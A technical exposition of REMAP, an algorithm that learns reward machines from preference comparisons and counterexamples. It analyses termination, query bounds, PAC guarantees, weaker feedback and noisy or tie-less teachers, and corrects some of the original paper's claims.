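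- Let $e = \sigma \cdot e_0$, where $\sigma$ is one event. Then $e_0$ is also in $E$, because the learner only ever adds a suffix by putting one event in front of an existing one.
- Because the table is closed, some listed prefix $s_0$ has the same row as $s$. The machine is in the same state after $s_0$ as after $s$, so reading $s \cdot e$ ends where reading $s_0 \cdot \sigma \cdot e_0$ ends.
- The suffix $e_0$ is shorter than $e$, so by induction the label there is the entry for $s_0 \cdot \sigma \cdot e_0$. This is the entry of row $s_0$ in column $e$. Rows $s_0$ and $s$ are equal, so it is also the entry of row $s$ in column $e$.

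In the final table for *a\*b*, for example, row *a* has $v_b$ in column *b*. The machine reads *a* and stays in the state for ε, then reads *b* and moves to the state for *b*, whose label is $v_b$.

No smaller machine can fit the constraints. If two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ have different rows, the rows differ in some column $e$, and the constraints imply a strict inequality between the values of $s_1 \cdot e$ and $s_2 \cdot e$. A machine that reached the same state after both prefixes would give both sequences the same output, so a machine that fits needs a separate state for each distinct row. If it has exactly that many states, each one corresponds to a single row, and the rows determine where every event leads. Such a machine is a member of the family with its states renamed.

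The target machine always fits the constraints, because they are true statements about it, so the solver always has at least one solution. For the same reason, the learner never proposes a machine with more than $n$ states, where $n$ is the number of states in the smallest machine for the target. A machine that the teacher accepts computes the target function with at most $n$ states, so it is the smallest machine.

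### Every counterexample adds a state or a known output

Counting states is enough to prove that L* stops, but not that REMAP does, because a counterexample in REMAP may correct only a value without adding a state. Hsiung and colleagues therefore track both the number of states in the current proposal and the number of classes whose value the teacher has revealed through a counterexample. Neither number can fall, because rows that differ still differ after the table grows and the learner keeps every value it has learned. The number of states is at most $n$, and the number of known values is at most $|\Sigma^O|$, the number of possible outputs. So the learner must stop if every counterexample raises at least one of these numbers.

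Each counterexample $c$ comes with the value of one sequence, which belongs to one class, so it can reveal at most one new value (Lemma 1). What happens otherwise depends on where $c$ stood before the teacher returned it. Hsiung and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Case | The counterexample $c$ | Known values | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | was already in the table, and its class had a wrong output | one more | may stay the same |
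| 2a | is new, and ties with a class that had the right output | may stay the same | at least one more |
| 2b | is new, and ties with a class that had a wrong output | one more | may stay the same |
| 2c | is new, and ties with nothing in the table | one more | at least one more |

The target *a\*b* shows three of these cases. Suppose again that the learner knows only that outputs come from {0, 1, 5}, and that its first proposal has two states with outputs 0 and 5. If the teacher returns *b*, which is in the table, the learner finds that $v_b = 1$ (case 1). If the teacher returns *ab*, which is not in the table, the learner adds *a* and *ab* to $S$ and finds that *ab* ties with *b* (case 2b). The rows of *a* and *ab* repeat those of ε and *b*, so the next proposal has the same two states with one corrected output. If the teacher returns *bab*, whose true value is 0, the sequence ties with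 ε. The solver had already given that class the output 0, so the error is in the proposal's structure (case 2a).

Case 2c occurs in the Coffee task if the learner first proposes the one-state machine that always outputs 0. The counterexample *co* ranks above everything in the table, so it forms its own class, with the known value 1. A new class always adds a new state because no existing state carries its label. In this run, the number of states goes from one to three.

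Only Case 2a could break the proof, because the teacher may return a value that the learner already knows. The learner then gains no new information about the outputs, so the number of states must grow for the proof to hold, and it does.

Suppose that $c$ ties with a class to which the solver had given the right output, and that the next closed and consistent table has no more distinct rows than the last one. Prefixes whose rows differed in the old table still have different rows in the new one, so they account for all of its distinct rows. Each event leads where it led before, because the new rows agree with the old ones on the old columns. So the new machine has the same states and transitions as the old one.

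After reading $c$, both machines end in the same state, which belongs to some old prefix $s$. The new table contains $c$, and a machine always reproduces its own table, so $c$ and $s$ have the same representative. The state's label is therefore the class of $c$, and the solver had given that class the right output. The old machine would then have answered correctly on $c$, so $c$ would not have been a counterexample.

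This argument also covers the other cases. If a rejection leaves the number of states unchanged, the solver must have had the wrong output for the class of $c$, and the learner has now learned the correct one. So every rejection adds a state or a known value, which proves that REMAP terminates (Theorem 2 and its corollary). Hsiung and colleagues instead derive the growth from Theorem 1, for the situation in which the learner already knows the output of every class in the table, so that only one machine of that size fits. Their written proof doesn't treat a case 2a in which some other class still has a wrong output, but the argument above covers it.

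They also record case 2a as bringing no new value. This is right if the teacher revealed the value earlier. If the solver had only guessed or inferred it, as with *bab*, the feedback confirms it, and both quantities rise.

A run can stop well before the number of states and the number of known values both reach their limits, because the learner may guess output values correctly without being told. With only the outputs 0 and 1, REMAP proposes two machines for *a\*b*. It proposes the first when it has two states and knows no values, and the second when it has three states and knows one value. The teacher accepts the second machine although it has never confirmed the output of the class of *b*.

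### The number of equivalence queries

Theorem 3 gives the query counts. Its first part is that REMAP asks at most

$$n + |\Sigma^O| - 1$$

equivalence queries. To prove this, Hsiung and colleagues draw the two quantities as coordinates on a grid. The learner starts at one state and no known values and can go no further than $n$ states and $|\Sigma^O|$ known values. Each step goes at least one unit up or one unit to the right, so the number of steps is at most the "taxi distance" between the two corners, $(n-1) + |\Sigma^O|$.

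Each step happens when the teacher rejects a proposal, so the taxi distance limits the number of counterexamples. The accepted proposal adds one more query. Taken at face value, the proof gives at most $n + |\Sigma^O|$ equivalence queries in total.

The stated bound still holds when the last query is counted. Once the table contains $|\Sigma^O|$ classes, their order determines all their output values. A rejection that corrects only an output value can therefore happen only while the table has at most $|\Sigma^O| - 1$ classes, and each such rejection fixes the value of a different class. The total is at most $|\Sigma^O| - 1$ rejections that correct values, $n - 1$ rejections that reveal missing states, and one acceptance, or $n + |\Sigma^O| - 1$ queries.

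If the target uses only $V$ of the possible outputs, the same count gives a better bound, because the learner can have at most $V$ proposals rejected for wrong numbers, however many outputs are possible. For *a\*b* with the possible outputs 0, 1 and 5, the general bound is $3 + 3 - 1 = 5$. The worst case takes four queries, because the first proposal already has two states. Two rejections correct numbers, one reveals the missing state, and the teacher accepts the fourth proposal. L* needs at most $n = 3$ queries for any target of this size.

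### The number of comparisons

For the second part of Theorem 3, Hsiung and colleagues first bound the size of the table. The count is the same as for L*, with $m$ again the length of the longest counterexample, except that there may be $n + |\Sigma^O| - 1$ counterexamples instead of $n - 1$. So the table contains at most

$$\bigl(n + m(n + |\Sigma^O| - 1)\bigr)\,(1 + |\Sigma^I|)\,n$$

different sequences. For the Coffee task with two possible outputs, this gives 348, compared with 228 for L*.

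Hsiung and colleagues give the number of sequences as $O(mn^2)$. Sorting $N$ sequences with randomized quicksort takes on the order of $N \ln N$ comparisons, so they conclude that REMAP makes $O(mn^2 \ln(mn^2))$ preference queries.

The short form treats both alphabets as constants, which doesn't suit reward machines. An event is a set of propositions, so a labelling function that reports $|\mathcal{P}|$ propositions has $2^{|\mathcal{P}|}$ possible events. If the Coffee task's labelling function reported ten propositions, there would be 1,024 events instead of two, and the bound would rise from 348 sequences to 118,900. The number of sequences needed also grows, because the closed check requires a row for every listed prefix followed by every event. A four-state target with 1,024 events therefore requires at least 4,096 different sequences. Most of those events have the same effect in a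 typical task, but REMAP merges them into a single condition such as "at the coffee machine" only after it has learned the machine. Hsiung and colleagues mention other algorithms that learn automata with such conditions on their transitions directly, but say that none of them uses preference queries.

The theorem is about the expected number of comparisons, because Quicksort's $N \ln N$ is an average over its random choices. The proof also accounts for only one sort of all $N$ sequences, whereas REMAP may go through its whole sorted list every time it fills the table. The learner fills the table once at the start, once for each repair and once for each counterexample, which can come to roughly $2n + |\Sigma^O|$ fills. One pass through the list per fill gives a worst case of order $mn^3$, not $mn^2 \ln(mn^2)$.

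The number of queries stays polynomial either way. A learner that uses binary search to place each new sequence among the representatives avoids both problems, and its total number of queries is proportional to $N$ when the set of outputs is fixed.

### Long counterexamples

The bound has a factor of $m$ because the learner adds every prefix of every counterexample to $S$. A counterexample with a thousand events can add as many as a thousand rows, plus all their extensions, even if the proposal lacks only one state.

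Research on L* has found more efficient ways to use a counterexample. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) describes two of them. Maler and Pnueli add all the counterexample's suffixes to $E$ instead, which makes the consistency check unnecessary. Rivest and Schapire add a single suffix, chosen so that the next proposed machine must have more states. They find this suffix by checking how the answer changes when the learner replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the listed prefix for the state the proposed machine reaches after reading that beginning.

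Hsiung and colleagues do not use this method, but it also works with comparisons because it needs only equality. The machine reads the first $i$ events of the counterexample $c$, and the learner replaces those events with the listed prefix for the state reached. The result is $c$ itself for $i = 0$ and a listed prefix $u$ for $i = m$. The learner first asks the teacher to compare $u$ with $c$. If they tie, the machine has put $c$ in a state with the right class, and only the value is wrong. The learner can record the correct value without adding rows. If they do not tie, the results stop tying with $c$ somewhere between $i = 0$ and $i = m$. Binary search finds such a point in about $\log_2 m$ comparisons, and the part of $c$ after it is the suffix to add.

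However, $E$ may then contain a suffix without containing that suffix's endings, and the induction behind Theorem 1 relied on those endings. As a result, the machine may not reproduce the table it was built from. If it doesn't, the learner has to process the same counterexample again.

Even the better methods still depend on $m$. According to Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples*, most active learning algorithms use binary search to shorten a counterexample, and it has been an open question for 25 years whether a polynomial algorithm can avoid any dependence on counterexample length.

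Lower bounds for learners that ask for values also imply lower bounds for learners that ask for comparisons. A learner that asks for values can answer any comparison with two value queries, and can find the value of a counterexample with one value query after the equivalence query. So if every learner that asks for values needs at least $Q$ value and equivalence queries in total, every learner that asks for comparisons needs at least $Q/2$ comparison and equivalence queries in total. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, by Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, proves bounds on the total number of queries for finite state machines and improves an earlier result from 1997.

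### Replacing the exact check with random tests

An exact equivalence query requires the teacher to check the proposal against the target on all sequences. This is straightforward if both are automata in the same program, but not if the teacher knows the target in some other form. The teacher can instead draw random sequences and look for one on which the proposal gives the wrong output. It returns that sequence with its true value, or accepts the proposal if it finds none.

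The learner can then no longer be certain of getting the right machine, and the guarantee becomes PAC identification ("probably approximately correct"). Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the probability distribution from which the teacher draws its sequences. Choose a tolerated share of errors $\eta$ and a tolerated risk $d$. (Hsiung and colleagues write ε for the share of errors, but here ε is the empty sequence.) The algorithm must always stop, and with probability at least $1 - d$ it must return a machine $\hat f$ for which

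$$P_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(\hat f(s) \neq f(s)\bigr) \le \eta.$$

The criterion is Valiant's, and Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares it with learning from equivalence queries. For REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues prove that it holds if the teacher draws at least

$$m_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + k \ln 2\right) \right\rceil$$

independent sequences for the $k$-th equivalence query (Theorem 4). Termination carries over from the exact case, because every counterexample is still a real one with its true value. The rest of the proof adds up small risks:

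1. Suppose that the $k$-th proposal is bad, meaning that its share of errors is greater than $\eta$. One random sequence then fails to expose it with probability less than $1 - \eta$.
2. All $m_k$ sequences fail to expose it with probability less than $(1-\eta)^{m_k}$, which is at most $e^{-\eta m_k}$.
3. The choice of $m_k$ makes this at most $d \cdot 2^{-k}$.
4. REMAP can return a bad machine only if the teacher accepts a bad proposal at some query $k$. The probability of this is at most $\sum_k d \cdot 2^{-k} \le d$.

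The required number of tests rises with $k$ because each query is another chance for the teacher to accept a bad machine, and these risks must sum to at most $d$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the teacher draws 369 sequences for the first query and about 69 more for each query than for the one before it. A target with three states and two outputs, such as *a\*b*, allows at most four queries, which take at most 369 + 439 + 508 + 577 = 1,893 sequences.

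Theorem 5 adds up these numbers over a whole run. The total is

$$O\left(n + |\Sigma^O| + \frac{1}{\eta}\left((n+|\Sigma^O|)\ln\frac{1}{d} + (n+|\Sigma^O|)^2\right)\right).$$

Hsiung and colleagues add up sample sizes that are sufficient for each query. This shows that the total is enough, although they describe it as the least number of sequences the teacher needs to draw. They point out that the total depends on the number of outputs as well as the number of states, whereas Angluin's corresponding result for L* depends only on the number of states.

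The squared term comes from halving the tolerated risk at each query. Any series of risks that sums to $d$ would also work in the proof. If the $k$-th query gets a risk of $d / (k(k+1))$, the term $k \ln 2$ becomes $\ln(k(k+1))$, which grows much more slowly. For a run with 50 queries and the same $\eta$ and $d$, the total falls from about 103,000 sequences to about 45,000.

The guarantee limits errors only on sequences drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose the teacher always draws ten events at random, with *a* and *b* equally likely. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences, nine *a*'s and then *b*, has value 1 under *a\*b*. A machine that always outputs 0 is wrong on less than 0.1% of such sequences, so it satisfies the definition for $\eta = 0.01$, although it captures nothing of the task. Theorem 4 relaxes only the equivalence queries, so the comparisons must still be exact.

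### Later proposals can be worse

In their proof of Theorem 4, Hsiung and colleagues also claim that the share of errors falls or stays the same from each proposal to the next. They argue that a counterexample moves a misclassified sequence into the right class, and that a sequence known to be classified correctly remains so.

That is true of sequences in the table whose class has a known value, but not of the rest, and most sequences are outside the table. Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Bigger is Not Always Better* that each machine L* proposes has more states and agrees with more observations than the last, but that its shortest counterexample may be shorter. If that happens, then under a distribution that puts all its weight on the new, shorter counterexample, the earlier machine is always right and the later one always wrong. Theorem 4 allows any distribution, so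 the claim fails for L*. It also fails for REMAP, which proposes the same machine as L* when there are two outputs and both occur in the table.

In the Coffee task, for example, the learner's first proposal always outputs 0, and its second wrongly outputs 1 for every coffee run after the first. On sequences of ten random events, with *c* and *o* equally likely, the first machine is wrong on the 9 of 1,024 sequences that end with the first delivery (0.9%). The second machine gets those 9 right but outputs 1 on 196 others (19%), so the learner has gone from a machine that meets the 1% tolerance to one that does not.

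Smetsers and colleagues change L* so that the shortest counterexample never gets shorter, and their preliminary experiments suggest that this reduces the number of equivalence queries. Their change would not help here because the shortest counterexample grows from two events (*co*) to five (such as *cooco*), so the second machine is better by their measure. No single measure of distance can guarantee fewer errors under every distribution.

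REMAP can also get worse in a way that L* cannot, because the solver may change a value it had guessed correctly. For example, suppose the target outputs 2 after any sequence ending in *b* and 0 otherwise, and the possible outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 5. The first closed table has the correct two states. If the solver assigns 5 to sequences ending in *b* and 0 to the rest, the machine is wrong only on sequences ending in *b*, and the teacher's counterexample reveals that their value is 2. The other state's value must be below 2, so the solver may switch it from 0 to 1. If one sequence in ten ends in *b*, the error rate then rises from 10% to 90%. The next counterexample reveals that the other value is 0, which makes the machine correct.

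None of this affects Theorem 4. The proof treats each query separately, and the teacher draws new sequences for each proposal. The risk of accepting a bad $k$-th proposal is therefore at most $d \cdot 2^{-k}$ whether the previous proposal was better or worse, and the sum over $k$ requires only this bound. In the Coffee example, the second machine fails about one in five random tests, so the probability that it passes all 439 is below $10^{-40}$.

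The claim would matter for a learner that reaches its query limit before the teacher accepts a machine. Its latest machine might not be its best, so the learner would have to keep the earlier ones and test them all on the same sample.

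## What comparisons alone can and cannot determine

REMAP's teacher compares sequences and gives a numerical value with each counterexample. If the teacher answered every possible comparison correctly but never gave a value, the learner would know the complete ranking of all sequences. That ranking is enough to find every state and transition of the smallest machine, but not always its outputs.

### The ranking fixes the states and only orders the outputs

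Two prefixes lead to the same state of the smallest machine if they tie whenever the same continuation is added to both, so ties alone determine the states and transitions. The teacher's strict preferences rank the classes of tied sequences.

Comparisons determine the target only up to a strictly increasing change of outputs. If $h$ is a strictly increasing function on the outputs, then for any sequences $s$ and $t$, $h(f(s)) > h(f(t))$ exactly when $f(s) > f(t)$, so teachers with targets $f$ and $h \circ f$ answer every comparison the same way. Conversely, suppose two targets $f$ and $g$ produce the same answers. Then the map sending each output $f(s)$ to $g(s)$ is well defined, because sequences that tie under $f$ also tie under $g$, and it is strictly increasing, because $f(s) > f(t)$ implies $g(s) > g(t)$.

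Theorem 1 of Hsiung and colleagues is the corresponding result for a finite table. The argument for the complete ranking is not in their paper, but it uses only their definition of a preference query.

If the target has $k$ classes and there are $p$ possible outputs, comparisons leave $\binom{p}{k}$ possible labellings. For three classes and five outputs, this is 10. If the teacher said only "equal" or "different", 60 would remain, because the learner could also permute the outputs. When $k = p$, only one labelling fits, so comparisons determine the machine completely. This is the case for a reward machine that outputs only 0 and 1, each at least once, if the learner knows that these are the possible rewards.

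The outputs can be ordered classes instead of rewards. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a learner could sort vehicle manoeuvres into safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. If the target uses only three of these classes, four labellings fit the ranking, and the learner can't tell whether the worst manoeuvres are dangerous or fatal. If the target gives every sequence the same output, all comparisons are ties, and the learner can't distinguish a task that never gives a reward from one that gives the same reward at every step.

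### The wrong numbers can change the best policy

Suppose that the possible rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that a target has three classes, which we can call low, middle and high. An agent can choose between two routes of two steps each. The first earns the middle reward twice, and the second earns the low reward and then the high one. The table shows the undiscounted totals for three labellings that fit the same ranking:

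| Low, middle, high | First route | Second route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | tie |
| 0, 1, 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | second |
| 0, 3, 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | first |

Of the ten possible labellings, three make the routes equal, five make the second better and two make the first better. The learner may therefore have every state and transition right and still lead the agent to choose the wrong route.

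Even with two classes, a solver can choose rewards that make the wrong policy optimal when episodes vary in length. In the Coffee task, let the possible rewards be 0, 1 and 5. The true machine gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 otherwise, but a solver could also choose 5 for the delivery and 1 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the successful four-step walk then has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \cdot 5 \approx 6.4$. An agent that wanders forever receives 1 per step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The best policy under this machine is never to deliver the coffee, because the delivery ends the episode.

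Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same number to all rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged if every policy runs for the same number of steps, but it can change the best policy if the agent can influence when the episode ends, as in the Coffee task. Any order-preserving change of two outputs combines these two operations, so with two classes only the addition can change which policy is best. With three or more classes, the spacing between the outputs also matters.

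### Strong and weak feedback

REMAP therefore needs some absolute information to guarantee an exact machine. In the theorems, the teacher provides it through strong feedback, giving the true value with each counterexample. This amounts to answering a membership query for a sequence that the teacher chooses. Hsiung and colleagues also define two weaker kinds of feedback, but leave feedback of varying strength to future work. With weak feedback, the teacher says only that the proposed value is wrong. With subset feedback, it names a set of outputs that contains the true value.

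When the table holds $k$ classes, the order restricts each class to $p-k+1$ possible outputs. With weak feedback, each rejection that corrects only an output rules out one possibility for one class, so it takes at most $k(p-k)$ such rejections to determine all the outputs. Strong feedback reduces this bound to $k$, because each such rejection determines the output of one class.

| Possible outputs | Classes in the table | Strong feedback, at most | Weak feedback, at most |
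|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

An unlucky run can reach these numbers. This happens, for example, if the true outputs are the $k$ lowest, the solver always picks the highest values that still fit, and the teacher gives counterexamples for the lowest class until its value is right, then for the next class, and so on.

REMAP would still terminate with weak feedback. The argument for strong feedback showed that if a rejection adds no state, the solver had the wrong output for the counterexample's class. Weak feedback rules out that output, so every rejection either adds a state or eliminates a value. The $j$-th class to appear can lose at most $p-j$ values this way, because the order has already excluded the rest. The learner therefore needs at most

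$$n + \sum_{j=1}^{k}(p-j)$$

equivalence queries, where $k$ is now the number of classes in the target. For two outputs that both occur, this is $n+1$, the same as with strong feedback, because ruling out one of two outputs reveals the other. If there are five outputs and the target uses them all, it is $n+10$ instead of $n+4$.

The counterexample matters much more than the number that comes with it. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) considers a teacher who answers membership queries but rejects wrong machines with a bare "no", and proves that no learner can always learn the target from such a teacher with a polynomial number of queries. In the proof, the target accepts a single sequence of length $m$. The teacher answers "no" to every query, and each answer rules out at most one candidate. With two events and $m = 20$, there are over a million candidates, although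 each needs only 22 states.

The same argument works against a learner that asks for comparisons. The teacher reports a tie every time, and each tie rules out at most two candidates.

### A teacher who returns a wrongly ordered pair

Weak feedback still requires more than a ranking. To reject the value 5 for a sequence, the teacher must know that its true value is not 5. Someone who can only rank sequences could not do this, but could notice that a proposed machine ranks two sequences in the wrong order.

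Hsiung and colleagues define a suitable standard, which they call order-respecting equivalence. A machine $\hat f$ meets it if, for every pair of sequences $s$ and $t$, there is a relation $R$ among =, > and < such that

$$\hat f(s)\; R\; \hat f(t) \iff f(s)\; R\; f(t).$$

Taken literally, this condition is always true. If $\hat f(s) > \hat f(t)$ but $f(s) < f(t)$, we can choose "=" for $R$, which is false on both sides, so the two sides agree. The definition presumably means that whichever relation holds between $\hat f(s)$ and $\hat f(t)$ must also hold between $f(s)$ and $f(t)$. A machine that meets this version matches the target up to an order-preserving change of outputs. Hsiung and colleagues note that exact equivalence implies order-respecting equivalence, and they work only with exact equivalence.

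We can still build a learner for the weaker standard from parts of REMAP. The teacher accepts a machine that ranks every pair correctly, and otherwise returns a pair that it ranks wrongly. The learner adds both sequences and all their prefixes to $S$, fills the table with comparisons and repairs it as usual. It can label the classes $1, 2, \dots, k$ from lowest to highest, so it does not need a solver or a list of possible outputs.

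Such a teacher can reject at most $n-1$ machines, by much the same argument as for REMAP. Each rejection adds at least one distinct row to the table. Otherwise, the new machine would have the same states, transitions and classes as the old one, and so would rank the returned pair wrongly again. This is impossible because the new table contains both sequences with their correct ranks, and a machine always agrees with the table it was built from.

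So every rejection adds at least one state, and the learner needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, as in L*. Its table grows somewhat faster than in L* because each rejection comes with two sequences.

For *a\*b*, the first proposal has two states and places *bab* above ε. The teacher can return this pair as a counterexample, since the two sequences actually tie. The second proposal has the correct three states, and the teacher accepts it.

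If the learner needs the outputs, it can then query the value of one sequence in each class. This takes at most $p$ numbers in total, whereas REMAP's teacher gives a number with every rejection, up to $n+p-2$ in total. The person's effort is also easier to track, since the learner queries values only after the structure is right.

A teacher program that holds the target as an automaton can easily check a proposed machine by running the two side by side on the same events and recording which outputs occur together. The proposed machine ranks all sequences correctly exactly when a higher output in one machine always goes with a higher output in the other. A person could instead rank a random sample of sequences and look for disagreements with the machine's ranking, but this finds an error only if the sample contains both sequences of a wrongly ordered pair.

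Researchers in program verification have already used counterexamples of this kind. To prove that a system can never reach a bad configuration, Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, look for a set of configurations that contains every starting point, excludes the bad ones, and contains $w_2$ whenever it contains $w_1$ and the system can move from $w_1$ to $w_2$. Their teacher can reject a proposed set by returning a pair $(w_1, w_2)$ that breaks the last condition. If $f$ outputs 1 for configurations in the set and 0 for all others, the pair shows that $f(w_1) \le f(w_2)$ must hold and that the proposal violates it.

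### From comparisons back to values

Suppose that, for each of the $p$ possible outputs, the learner knows a sequence that produces it. Binary search among these sequences then finds the value of any other sequence in at most $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor$ comparisons. That is one comparison for two or three outputs, two for four to seven, and six for a hundred. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5, the learner only needs one sequence known to be worth 1. Any other sequence is worth 1 if it ties with that one, 0 if it ranks lower and 5 if it ranks higher.

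A learner with these examples can run L* unchanged. It fills the table with numbers, needs no unification or solver, and asks at most $n$ equivalence queries. Since two membership queries can answer any comparison, the two kinds of query are equally powerful with the examples, up to these small factors. The examples supply at most one absolute fact for each output.

The learner can get an example by asking the teacher for the value of a sequence, or for a description of a sequence that earns a given reward. The second request may be easier for a person, because someone who designs a task can probably say immediately what would deserve the top reward.

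### When the teacher may not report a tie

Many interfaces that collect human preferences show two options and require the person to pick one. REMAP cannot use such answers, because it treats two cells as equal only if the teacher reports a tie. Without ties, every sequence forms its own class and the table never closes, just as it would without unification. The learner therefore never reaches the solver, which would have detected that there are more classes than outputs.

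The number of outputs gives a partial clue. Among any $p+1$ sequences at least two must tie, but the learner doesn't know which.

If the teacher breaks ties in some fixed way but always answers correctly when the values differ, the learner can rank the 14 sequences in the final table for *a\*b*. The twelve with value 0 come first and the two with value 1 come last, but the learner can't tell from the ranking where the value changes. Even if it knows that both outputs occur, the boundary could be in any of 13 places, and finding it by binary search would take up to four membership queries.

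A teacher who breaks ties at random gives more information. If it answers correctly whenever the values differ, the learner can ask the same question several times, and any change in the answer proves a tie. For a tied pair, the chance of ten identical answers in a row is 1 in 512. Similarly, a teacher who always picks the first option when two are equal will choose a different sequence when the learner swaps the order.

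### One wrong tie

The opposite mistake is a tie between sequences with different values. REMAP's merges are permanent, so it cannot undo the damage.

Suppose the learner uses ε as the pivot in its first table for *a\*b*, and the teacher correctly reports that *a* ties with ε but wrongly reports that *b* does too. All three sequences then belong to one class, the table is closed and consistent, and the learner proposes a one-state machine, perhaps with output 0. If the teacher returns *b* with the value 1, the learner changes the output of the whole class to 1. If the teacher then returns ε with the value 0, the class's output must equal both 0 and 1, so the solver finds no solution and REMAP stops without a machine.

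The learner could have caught the mistake by also comparing *a* with *b*. The teacher would have ranked *b* higher, contradicting the two ties. But sorting skips this comparison because the learner has already inferred that *a* and *b* tie.

A false tie shows up sooner when the learner has already recorded an inequality between the two classes. Unification turns that inequality into $v < v$, which no number satisfies. The solver then detects that the answers conflict, but it can't identify which one is wrong.

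Comparing all pairs makes it possible to find a wrong answer. Among the same 14 sequences, if only the answer for ε and *b* is wrong, each of the other twelve sequences forms a contradictory triple with these two, because it ties with one and differs from the other. That pair therefore appears in twelve contradictions, while every other pair appears in at most one. Comparing all pairs takes at least twice as many comparisons as sorting.

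People are likely to produce more systematic false ties, by calling two sequences equal when the difference is too small to notice. Suppose that the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the teacher notices only differences of 2. Sequences worth 1 then tie with everything, and the machine that the learner produces depends on which pivot its sorting procedure picks at random. If the pivot is worth 1, the learner merges all three classes. If it is worth 0, the learner merges 0 with 1 and keeps 2 separate. If it is worth 2, the learner merges 1 with 2 and keeps 0 separate.

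Repeating a query helps only if the errors vary. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, study membership answers from a language model, whose errors often persist when a query is repeated. For each of several binary strings, they asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether the string represents a number divisible by 3. For some strings, the model was right less than half the time, so taking a majority vote over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely.

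The learner of Chen and colleagues treats two prefixes as the same state if their rows disagree on no more suffixes than noise would explain. If each answer is wrong with probability $\eta$, two answers that should be the same differ with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, and the learner adds a tolerance that shrinks as it tests more suffixes. With $\eta = 0.1$, 100 suffixes and a significance level of 0.05, the threshold is about $0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32$. The equivalence queries are exact, so true counterexamples can correct wrong merges. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges when these queries are exact.

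A similar test should work for comparisons and need fewer answers. To check whether $s$ and $t$ lead to the same state, the learner can compare $s \cdot e$ with $t \cdot e$ for each suffix $e$. If the states are the same, every correct answer is a tie, so the share of other answers is the error rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, this share is 0.10 instead of 0.18, and the learner asks one question per suffix instead of two.

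Two distinct states may differ on very few suffixes. In the Coffee task's table, $q_0$ and HALT differ in only one of three columns. No statistical test can reliably separate such states when the noise is larger than the difference, so the learner would still need an exact equivalence check.

### When the teacher refuses to compare

A teacher may also decline to answer because two sequences seem impossible to compare. This matters only if the learner cannot infer the comparison from other answers. For example, if the teacher will not compare ε with *b* but says that *a* ties with ε and ranks below *b*, the learner can infer that ε ranks below *b*.

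For example, a person might compare only sequences of the same length. For *a\*b* with the outputs 0 and 1, these comparisons determine every value except that of ε. At every length from one upwards, exactly one sequence ranks above the others, so it must be worth 1 and the others 0. The smallest machine has three states if ε is worth 0 and four if it is worth 1, so a learner that chooses the smaller machine finds the target.

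If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 5, each length has three possible labellings, and no answer relates sequences of different lengths. A machine could output 1 for *b*, 5 for *ab* and 1 for *aab*. The unknown numbers can therefore affect the states, which never happens with a complete ranking. The smallest machines that fit the answers again have the three correct states, and there are three such machines, one for each choice of two outputs.

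In general, finding the smallest machine is much harder when answers are missing. When the table is full, L* treats each group of equal rows as a state. A row with an empty cell, however, may match two rows that have a 0 and a 1 in that cell and therefore belong to different states. The learner has to search for a way to assign rows to states.

Grinchtein and Leucker (2006) studied this problem for membership queries in *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*. In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) consider a teacher who answers "yes", "no" or "don't care", and seek the smallest automaton that gets every "yes" and "no" right. They recall that deciding whether an automaton with a given number of states can do this is NP-hard, even if two finite automata describe the "yes" and "no" sequences.

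A learner that can only compare sequences faces the same difficulty. If there are two outputs and the learner knows a sequence worth 0, comparing any other sequence with it gives "equal", "higher" or a refusal, which correspond to "no", "yes" and "don't care".

The algorithm by Laumen and colleagues stores the answers in a tree of sequences and looks for sequences that must lead to different states, because some continuation gets a "yes" after one and a "no" after the other. If n sequences all differ from each other in this way, the machine needs at least n states. An SMT solver then searches for a machine with n states that fits all the answers. If there is none, the learner tries one more state, so the first machine the teacher accepts is the smallest. In the worst case, the number of queries is exponential in the number of states.

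The algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 test problems within 200 seconds each, while an earlier method based on L* solved 1,073. The problems were built from random automata with 4 to 23 states and two events, and the teacher knew the values of only 20 random strings of length 30 and their prefixes. At 23 states, the algorithm solved 54 of 95 problems and the earlier method solved 4. The solver took up more than 95% of the running time on most problems. Many reward machines are small enough for this kind of search, although they may have many more than two events.

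Stan and colleagues avoid part of the search by not requiring the smallest machine. Their teacher may answer "don't know", but may also supply relative facts of the form "if $w_1$ is accepted, so is $w_2$". Their learner keeps a single table with empty cells and passes all the open questions to a SAT solver at once. Any valid set proves that their system is safe, so its size matters little. The choice of machine matters more when learning a person's reward machine, because two machines that fit the same answers can reward an agent differently on sequences the person would have cared about.

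"Don't care" is the natural answer for sequences that can never occur. If *a\*b* describes a task that ends with the first *b*, such sequences make up most of REMAP's final table. A teacher who declined to rank them would care only that sequences of *a*'s are worth 0 and that a first *b* after them is worth 1. Two states are enough for that, and REMAP's first proposal already gets all of these sequences right, so REMAP would never receive the counterexample *bab* or add a third state.

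## Comparing total reward instead of the last output

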